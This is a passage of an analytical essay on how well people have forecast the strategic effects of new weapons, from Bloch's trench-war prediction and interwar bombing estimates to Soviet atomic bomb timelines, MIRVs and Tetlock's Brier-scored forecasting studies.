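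The evidence from 1914 doesn't settle the matter. Moltke wanted war sooner because Russia was growing stronger. Lieber's supporters can call that power politics, in which no particular weapon played a role. Van Evera's supporters can answer that Russia's growth frightened the generals only because they thought attackers would win. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need to find a similar power shift among leaders who thought defenders would win, and see whether they also wanted war sooner.

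Nuclear weapons come closest to providing that test. Once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, neither could hope to conquer the other, so on a simple reading of offence-defence theory their rivalry should have relaxed, but it lasted for decades. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) describes the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never really accepted being deterred, and that its war plans reflected an ambition to make nuclear war winnable. That fits Lieber's argument, but the two superpowers never fought each other directly, which fits offence-defence theory.

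*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) suggests how both could be right. States may compete whatever weapons they have, but technology and geography together determine whether attacking is a workable way to get what they want. If so, someone who studied only the weapons could learn something about whether a rivalry would turn violent, but not whether one would arise.

### The missile gap

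In the late 1950s the United States built weapons to counter a Soviet force that did not exist. It had already made a similar mistake about aircraft in 1955, when its intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. That fleet never appeared. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes this error to mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary will do what one would do oneself. The United States had a large force of intercontinental bombers, so its analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would want one too.

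In October 1957, a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could do that could also carry a warhead to America. The launch and Khrushchev's boasts persuaded American officials that the Soviet Union would pull ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The officials had judged the rocket's range correctly, but they were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet leaders had chosen to build.

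Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, concluded that the United States tended to respond to the threat it anticipated rather than the one that emerged. A missile programme takes years, so the government may have already committed itself to a larger force by the time the threat proves smaller than expected. This only partly explains why the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, because the government could have cut its orders if it had wanted to.

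By the early 1970s many American scientists and commentators had generalised from the missile gap. They said the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and then built against the overestimate, which forced the Soviet Union to respond. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, checked the claim by comparing 51 forecasts with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates. The forecasts came from the defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress between 1962 and 1971, and each gave a high and a low figure for a future Soviet force. He chose these reports because their forecasts were precise and because the secretaries used them to justify their own programmes.

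| Soviet force | Forecasts | Midpoint above the real number | Average midpoint as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range land missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high figure exceeded the real number in only nine of the 51 cases. The errors didn't shrink as satellites and other sources improved. A forecast from February 1962 gave a range of 350 to 650 land-based missiles by mid-1967, which included the real number, about 570. But in January 1968, after the Soviet force had more than doubled in a year, from 340 to 720 launchers, the Pentagon predicted that the building would slow down, and its forecast for 1972 was far too low.

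Wohlstetter blamed an American theory that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy some of its enemy's cities. Many officials believed this and assumed that Soviet leaders did too. This was mirror-imaging again, but now it made the forecasts too low. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), James Schlesinger, a strategist who later became defence secretary, had made a similar complaint in 1968. He traced both the exaggerated fears of the 1950s and the misplaced hopes of the 1960s to the idea of a "rational" enemy who shared American values. Because the same idea had led to errors in both directions, an analyst could not have fixed the problem by adding or subtracting a standard correction.

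Wohlstetter's test is open to good objections. His 51 forecasts are not independent, since they come from one department and cover the same four forces year after year. They also begin in 1962, just after officials had publicly embarrassed themselves by guessing too high. And he counted launchers, which does not measure how good the missiles were.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet long-range missiles could do. American estimates of the missiles' accuracy, and of how well Soviet silos would withstand an attack, led many people to believe that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. That fear was largely responsible for the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Wohlstetter was right that the forecasts of the 1960s were too low, but soon after he wrote,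 new overestimates were adding to the arms competition.

Wohlstetter's stronger objection to the simple action-reaction story, in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, is that a government which expects a large threat may decide that responding is hopeless. McNamara gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for not building a thick missile defence of American cities. Low estimates can instead encourage a response. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because early studies assumed that Soviet long-range missiles would not arrive before the late 1960s. Richardson's equations don't allow for either case, because in them more enemy arms always push a state to build more. Both of Wohlstetter's examples concern defences, however, which become less useful as the attacking force grows, so governments may react differently when they are buying missiles.

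He also noted that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since a plateau between 1956 and 1961. That rules out an endless upward spiral in American budgets. But Americans feared a bomber gap and then a missile gap during the plateau, so it is also roughly what we would expect if fear had driven the spending.

Opponents of new American nuclear forces still say that rivals would match American restraint, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) replies that these opponents misunderstand the history of the Cold War. Wohlstetter's position was more modest than either. He argued that officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly, and that none of these results dictated what they would build.

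### Psychology and hype

More recently, researchers studying new weapons have mostly stopped looking for a single effect of each technology. In 2019 Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge edited a collection of studies on cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, hypersonic vehicles and other emerging technologies. They concluded that a technology can affect stability in several ways at once, some of them contradictory, and that these effects depend on circumstances. In one of the studies, Jacquelyn Schneider described how digital networks make a military more effective but also more vulnerable, because an enemy may gain a great deal by disabling the networks first.

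The conclusion that "it depends" helps a forecaster only if someone says what it depends on. In the same collection, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that some technologies favour attackers when both sides have invested little and defenders when both have invested a lot. With software that finds security flaws, for example, an attacker at first needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If both sides search hard enough, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws. An analyst who labelled such software "offensive" could therefore be right one year and wrong a few years later, but analysts can at least try to measure investment.

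The 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, introduced by Trinkunas and Lin, pays more attention to the people using the technology. Behavioural research finds that leaders depart from rational choice in large and systematic ways, especially when they are surprised or short of time, whereas older theories of deterrence assumed these departures were small and random. Rose McDermott argues in the roundtable that new technologies will make the problem worse, because they shorten crises and push leaders towards mental shortcuts. If leaders' mistakes do follow patterns, a forecaster could in principle allow for them.

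Michael Horowitz describes users who swing from unreasonable scepticism to overconfidence as they become familiar with a new system, so they might ignore a warning one year and believe the same warning too readily in another. Even with older equipment, much can depend on the person who receives the warning. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear climbing into a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer realised the error before interceptors carrying nuclear weapons took off.

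Hype about a new weapon can raise nuclear risk long before a crisis. Herbert Lin argues that the American preference for technology over manpower and the habits of military procurement institutions produce unreasonable optimism about new weapons. Rivals may take such claims seriously. Since nobody yet knows what a half-developed weapon will do, a government may adopt a riskier nuclear posture as a precaution, much as the United States once armed against missiles that the Soviet Union had not built. Cameron Tracy discusses how hypersonic and other advanced weapons performed differently in Ukraine than predicted before the war.

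The psychological case is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Few leaders have managed a nuclear crisis, and none has done so with all of these technologies in service. Trinkunas and Lin acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have used many of them in a long war without nuclear escalation so far. Some of the time pressure also comes from how countries choose to deploy their weapons. The United States plans to be able to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack because their silos are vulnerable. Trinkunas and Lin argue that if it relied on submarines and aircraft instead, it could wait until it had confirmed that nuclear weapons had landed.

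### What a forecaster can read off a weapon

Wohlstetter's data show how far ahead technical knowledge could predict Soviet missile deployments. When American officials forecast only the completion of launchers that the Soviet Union had already started building, their average error was 3 per cent for land missiles and 2 per cent for submarine missiles. When they had to guess how many more it would start, the real increase was about three times the midpoint of their forecasts for land missiles and twice the midpoint for submarine missiles. A land missile launcher took about a year and a half to finish and a submarine one about two and a half years. Satellite photographs and some knowledge of construction were enough to forecast that far ahead, but later numbers depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made.

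Analysts can therefore predict some parts of a cycle fairly well from the technology. An engineer can estimate a missile's flight time, how many targets it can threaten, how long it takes to build and whether a satellite could count it. Those facts limit how quickly a power shift could happen and how long leaders would have to decide in a crisis. But the engineer can't tell from them whether a rival will buy the weapon, what the rival's generals will think it can do, or whether the two states have anything worth fighting over. Estimates of how another state's weapons perform can also be badly wrong, as they were for Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

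Conditional predictions are therefore the easiest to defend. An example is "If both sides keep these missiles in silos, and both believe that a first strike would succeed, a crisis will be harder to control." An analyst can check this by watching deployments, war plans and what officials say about them, whereas "These missiles will cause a war" claims too much. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make a conditional prediction about military AI in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They expect small wars to speed up competition in military AI, but say that whether this makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new systems favour attack or defence.

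## How well did people foresee the instabilities of past technologies?

Few of the best-known forecasts about new weapons were carefully conditional. In the 1890s Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had left finance to study war, announced that war between the great powers had become impossible. He spent eight years on a six-volume work in Russian, and the British journalist W. T. Stead published the last volume in English.

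### Bloch and the war of trenches

Bloch began his forecast in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899) with the rifle. An ordinary soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and with smokeless powder, firing no longer gave away his position. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could disable 336 of 400 attackers while they crossed 300 yards of open ground. He expected that everyone would dig in and that soldiers would need a spade as much as a rifle. After terrible slaughter early in the war, troops would no longer push attacks far enough to decide a battle. The armies would sit facing each other while the war bankrupted their countries, until hunger broke up their societies.

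Bloch's forecast reached people who could have used it. The Tsar sent the work to his war minister, and by Bloch's account a council of experts wanted every staff officer to have it. The experts' one strong disagreement with him was over the bayonet, which Bloch thought obsolete and General Dragomirov still revered. The officers Bloch spoke to broadly accepted his picture of the battlefield, but not his claim that war had become impossible.

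From late 1914 the Western Front looked much as Bloch had described it. H. G. Wells, in a wartime essay that HackerNoon reprints, wrote that after Germany's first rush the war had consisted almost entirely of failed attempts to get past the situation Bloch had predicted. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires collapsed during the war or soon after.

Wells allowed one exception, a German success in Poland after Russian munitions failed. Stead had suggested to Bloch that armies firing so fast might run out of ammunition, and Bloch had replied that there is always plenty of powder and shot. Bloch also expected armies to adopt rifles with a calibre of 3 millimetres, which they never did. In 1918 attacking armies, first German and then Allied, broke through again, which Bloch had thought impossible.

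His main claim, that a great war had become impossible, is harder to judge. He was badly wrong if he meant that the great powers would not fight, but many people would say he was right if he meant that they could gain nothing worth the losses. He told Stead that any attempt at a great war would end in suicide, which fits either reading. The difference would have mattered to a minister in 1910, who could relax on the first reading but on the second had to worry about a war that other governments wrongly thought they could win.

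### The bomber

German airships and aircraft killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). Between the wars, many people expected the next war to open with attacks on cities that would kill hundreds of times as many. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving as a senior member of the government, warned that "the bomber will always get through" (*The Blitz Companion*). He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's civilians faster than the enemy killed yours. If he was right, the side that struck first would have a great advantage.

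The official figures came from a 1924 Air Staff estimate, based on the raids of 1917 and 1918, that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, describes how other departments multiplied by 50 whenever the Air Staff raised its estimate of the bombs Germany could drop. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 came from. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that a 60-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties a ton, that means 600 tons of bombs a day.

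After 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. Psychiatrists from the London teaching hospitals suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Applying that ratio to the government's figures gave three or four million cases of panic and hysteria in six months. The police asked for 17,000 regular troops to help control the expected flight from London. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

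Titmuss compares the forecasts with the results in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter:

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities in 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1,200,000 in 60 days | About 235,000 in the whole war |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
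| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | About 222,000 in the whole war |

The expected mass panic didn't come either. Officials had found little evidence that it would, beyond reports that as many as 300,000 Londoners had once sheltered in the Underground during the First World War. Titmuss questions whether going to a shelter was a sign of panic, at a time when hardly anyone had thought about air raid precautions.

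The forecasts of deaths may have been too high partly because officials acted on them. They prepared shelters and moved people out of the cities, and both measures saved lives. Titmuss accepts this as part of the explanation, along with Germany's failure to attack at the outbreak of war. But the forecast of the weight of bombs Germany would drop was also far too high, and shelters could not have reduced that weight. Titmuss also blames a lack of research into what bombs do and an exaggerated respect for the power of dictators.

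Bombing left more people homeless than anyone had planned for. For every civilian killed, bombs drove 35 people out of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless for a time. A ton of bombs damaged more houses and hit fewer people than officials had expected. The authorities had prepared for mass graves but had too few places to house people who had been bombed out.

The forecasts also affected diplomacy. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful ruin and slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. Britain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938, including weak armed forces and a public that dreaded another war, so nobody can say how much the predicted casualties mattered. By 1945 British and American bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan. The forecasters were more wrong about what the German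 air force could do in 1939 than about what bombers could eventually do.

### The atomic bomb

In March 1940, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out the central idea of nuclear deterrence. They told British officials in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) that about a pound of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, and that no shelter could protect people from it on a large scale. They argued that the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb, so Britain should start work at once, even if it never meant to attack with one.

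When Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote their 1940 memorandum to British officials, they had no information that Germany was building a bomb. But the theory was public, and a plant to separate the uranium might be too small to notice, so Germany could have been building one undetected. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma, since the rival programme may not even exist. They also asked officials to keep the memorandum secret, because even a rumour might start a German scientist thinking along the right lines. This risk, that a warning draws others to the danger it describes, is called an attention hazard.

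The British government set up a committee to study the idea, and its 1941 report helped persuade the United States to build the bomb. Germany never came close to having one. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate of one pound, the one figure they had called uncertain, was much too low. Their mistake made a German bomb look easier to build than it was, which strengthened the case for hurrying.

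By 1944 some of the scientists were thinking about what would follow the war. The Danish physicist Bohr (1944) reminded Churchill in a letter of 22 May that physicists all over the world already knew the principles behind the bomb. In a memorandum of 3 July, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he warned that without an agreement on control "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to human security. He wanted the American and British governments to seek that agreement before the bomb was ready. On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the proposal in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

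Bohr gave no date, and no one can check a prediction of a "perpetual" menace. Officials soon accepted his basic point, that the American and British monopoly would not last. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945), the secretary of war, told President Harry Truman on 25 April 1945 that no other nation could build the weapon for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose this position eventually. Officials still disagreed about how long it would take other countries to build the weapon.

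On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory predicted in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that unless governments reached an agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

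The reasoning in the Franck Report was simple and easy to check. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts about nuclear power in 1940. The United States and its friends controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some uranium of its own. American industry could build more and better bombs, but a larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. The report proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island instead of using it on Japan without warning.

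The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds it unclear how far the Truman administration discussed the report. On 21 June the Interim Committee on atomic policy, chaired by Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members had already formed their own estimate after meeting industrialists on 1 June, believing that American production facilities were three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union's.

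General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave a much longer estimate. At a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 29 November, he said that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20. It would need five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland. Groves thought that others could learn the science in about two years but would struggle with the engineering. The plutonium works at Hanford had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, at least half of whom had needed special know-how. When the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed him, Groves agreed that his figure was a guess and added that the true one might be 40 or 50 years.

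The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected the American forecasts, most of which were too long:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast of a Soviet or other foreign bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years (1948–49) |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace (1952–55) |
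| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years (1951) |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in secrecy (1960–65) |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years (1951) |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

People with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. Gordin suggests that this was partly because of what they knew. Groves had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium for the United States and Britain, which seemed to give them control of the supply. But few people had ever prospected for uranium, and it turned out to be fairly common. Franck and colleagues made the better judgement by considering the size of the Soviet Union.

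Franck and colleagues were also lucky. They assumed that scientists would set the pace of the Soviet project, and Stalin made this roughly true by driving the rest of the economy hard. Gordin points out that uranium shortages and ruined industry did slow the project, as Groves had expected. But Groves didn't account for Stalin's ability to divert resources from the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and run spies inside the Manhattan Project. Franck and colleagues left most of this out too.

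The Franck Report's technical forecasts were less accurate than its political one. It said that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. It also warned that a rival would feel an overwhelming temptation to strike without warning, even against a larger arsenal. No nuclear state has yet done this to another, which better fits Frisch and Peierls's belief that the threat of retaliation would deter an attack.

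### Kennedy's 25 nuclear powers

After the Soviet Union built a bomb, forecasters tried to predict which countries would get one next. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

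China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and Israel is generally thought to have had one by about 1967. India exploded a device in 1974. That made seven countries with the bomb by 1975, if we count India, which did not build an arsenal until much later. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Kennedy may have been wrong because people believed his warning and acted to prevent what he predicted, which would make it a self-defeating prediction. He gave the warning while defending his attempt to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and said that it would come true "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August. In 1968 they opened for signature the non-proliferation treaty, under which member states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

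The treaty came into force in March 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were five or six nuclear powers that year instead of ten. The negotiations and American pressure that came before it might explain some of the gap. But West Germany and Japan, two of the countries most able to build a bomb, had still not done so when they ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s. Both had American protection. Sweden worked towards a bomb but gave up in the 1960s, partly because of the cost.

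So Kennedy's figures for 1970 and 1975 were probably too high from the start, though they are about right as a count of countries that could have built a bomb. The treaty probably deserves more credit for later decades, when more countries had the skills and joining had become normal. Nobody can tell how much more, because Kennedy's forecast assumed that efforts to stop proliferation would fail, and they did not wholly fail.

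### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s, American officials and senators foresaw that two inventions would feed the nuclear arms race. The superpowers agreed to restrain one and let the other go ahead.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming warheads, and multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Building either encourages rivals to build the other, because the easiest way to beat a defence is to send more warheads than it has interceptors. The Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, which gave the United States a reason to develop MIRVs.

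MIRVs also make it more tempting for both sides to strike first, even if neither builds more missiles. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each missile has one warhead, a state that fires everything destroys 500 enemy missiles and has none left. If each missile has three, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 and keep 333.

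In June 1967 McNamara, still defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied that defending people was moral. In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September, McNamara argued publicly that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" and warned of a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a thin defence against China.

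In August 1969 the Senate nearly blocked the missile defence's successor, Safeguard. An amendment to stop it failed on a 50–50 tie, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added his own vote against the amendment.

Senator Edward Brooke of Massachusetts led the opposition to MIRVs. In June 1969 he introduced a resolution calling for both superpowers to suspend MIRV tests. The timing mattered because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Each side could check a test ban by watching for the other's flight tests, but the ban would work only until one of them had finished testing. The United States had begun testing in August 1968. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader version of the resolution, which asked for a halt to deploying new strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind President Richard Nixon, and in June the Air Force began to deploy the Minuteman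 III, a missile with three warheads.

The two governments did discuss a MIRV ban that spring, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but each proposed terms that would have favored its own side. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, so that it could catch up, and the United States could not have verified such a ban.

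Missile defences were easier to limit because they needed huge radars that satellites could see, they were expensive, and many experts doubted they would work. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a protocol in 1974 cut this to one site. An interim agreement signed the same day as the treaty froze long-range land missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but it did not limit warheads.

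The treaty removed the main public argument for MIRVs, since American missiles no longer had to get through a large Soviet defence. The Pentagon kept deploying them anyway, partly in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The American lead was short, as the Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them around 1975. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so Americans began to worry about their own silos. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the decision, said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970.

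Brooke and his allies were right that the Soviet Union would follow the United States in building MIRVs, and that testing would end the chance of a ban. It is less clear whether MIRVs made nuclear war more likely. The superpowers never had a crisis that tested this, and Podvig found that Soviet missiles were less accurate than Americans feared. Defenders of the American decision can also argue that the Soviet Union would have built MIRVs whatever the United States did. A mutual ban would have tested that claim, but in 1970 neither government was willing to offer one on terms the other might accept.

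### Famous hits and vague words

Any list of remembered forecasts will make people look better at forecasting than they were, because correct forecasts are more likely to be remembered. More than a century after Bloch talked to Stead, Herrmann (2016) wrote an article in his memory in *The Great War*. The psychiatrists of 1938 have no such tribute, and Titmuss found their report because he was searching thousands of government papers for everything that officials had expected.

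Even a precise forecast that came true is weak evidence of foresight if enough people were guessing. Gordin found that estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb ranged from two years to 20 years to never. If ten people forecast that something will happen in two years, four years and so on up to 20, one of them will be right to within a year whenever it happens in that period. The Franck Report deserves more credit than a guess because its reasoning was good, but less than if it had been the only forecast.

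Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score. "The bomber will always get through" is true if it means that some bombers will, but false if it means that defences are useless. Gordin notes that most people who predicted a Soviet bomb never said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, or a stockpile and aircraft that could reach America. The Franck Report has the same weakness, because whether the Soviet Union had "drawn even" by 1955, ten years after the report, depends on what one counts. By then it had tested a hydrogen bomb but had far fewer weapons than the United States.

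Vagueness also let forecasters avoid being wrong. People who said "five years" in 1945 were saying it again in 1947 and 1949. The CIA had given both an earliest date and a probable date. After the test, the National Security Archive records, its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency was only a few months off. That was fair for the earliest date, mid-1950, but the probable date was nearly four years off, and the agency had made that forecast less than a year before the test. Many in Washington were not persuaded. Steury, in *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, lists this failure as the main specific complaint against the CIA's analysis office, which was broken up in 1950.

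### What the better forecasts had in common

Bloch, Franck and colleagues, and Brooke each began with a physical fact that was hard to overcome, then asked how a determined opponent would respond to it. Bloch began with the fact that men in the open could not survive massed rifle fire, Franck and colleagues with the fact that other countries' physicists already knew how fission worked, and Brooke with the fact that a satellite could not see inside a missile. The bomber forecasts also began with a fact, the casualty rate from bombing in 1917 and 1918, but officials multiplied that rate by ever larger bomb loads without asking whether it would still hold.

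The better forecasts also credited the rival with the ability to catch up. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could do what American industry had done. Franck and colleagues assumed that it could if the Soviet Union had a strong enough reason, which Hiroshima provided. Kennedy's forecast shows the opposite danger, of assuming that countries able to build a bomb will build one. Sweden and Japan had the skill but much less need, so a forecaster has to judge what a country wants as well as what it can do.

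These forecasters did best at predicting how the two sides would respond to each other, for example by digging trenches, catching up or copying a missile. They did worse at predicting the outcome. Bloch thought governments would have to give up war, the Franck scientists thought a rival could hardly resist a surprise attack, and British officials expected Londoners to panic.

People with inside knowledge sometimes forecast badly. Groves did, although few people knew more about building a bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed it, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one for a long time to come, and later admitted that this was "a bad guess". Outsiders were not reliably better. The psychiatrists, who had no access to secrets, were less accurate than the Air Staff.

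Being right also did little to give forecasters influence. Roosevelt and Churchill responded to Bohr by having him investigated, and 72 senators could not delay the Minuteman III. The bomber forecasts were badly wrong, yet they shaped hospital plans, evacuation and perhaps Britain's policy towards Hitler. The government's own experts made those forecasts and were asking ministers to prepare for a danger, whereas Bohr and Brooke were asking leaders to give up an advantage.

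## How far ahead can forecasters see in world politics?

A handful of famous forecasts is too few to show whether the forecasters were skilled or lucky, so since the 1980s researchers have asked many people for probabilities on questions with clear answers and scored every reply. Most of this work covers events no more than a few years away. One small study covered forecasts made 25 years ahead, and half of it was about the spread of nuclear weapons.

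### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance:

- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, but beating that score proves little when the events are rare. If one country in ten will acquire a weapon, a forecaster who gives every country a zero per cent chance scores 0.10 without knowing anything. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules like this one.

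Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events given a 20 per cent chance will happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If about one in ten countries will become unstable, giving every country a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a government decide which ones to worry about.

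### From experts to superforecasters

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly about the next one to five years, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) confirms that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. Specialists also had trouble beating a simple projection of past rates when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy or economic indicators. The further ahead the experts predicted, the less accurate they were. The paper rejects the common summary of the book, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

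In 2010 the US government set up a tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts (*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, 2026). Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation, he said that much of the best forecasting came from people working in teams. It also helped to give the best forecasters extra weight and to push the group's average away from 50 per cent. If everyone says 66 per cent, the real chance is probably higher, because each person knows only part of the evidence.

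The project called its best performers "superforecasters". A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is a large improvement, but 300 days is less than half the time Germany needed to build a dreadnought.

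### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people to look much further ahead. He had 13 forecasters in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 estimate how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. Fifteen of the forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine in border disputes or secession.

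By 2022 all the answers were in. India and Pakistan had declared themselves with tests in 1998, and North Korea first tested in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change, including those about Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine. Tetlock and colleagues calculated these average Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
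| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change actually happened over that period. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the rule takes skill.

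The nuclear specialists were better than the non-specialists at identifying which countries would carry out nuclear tests. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave the countries that later did so an average chance of 72 per cent, compared with 52 per cent from the non-specialists. They gave the rest 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. When the specialists put the chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the non-specialists.

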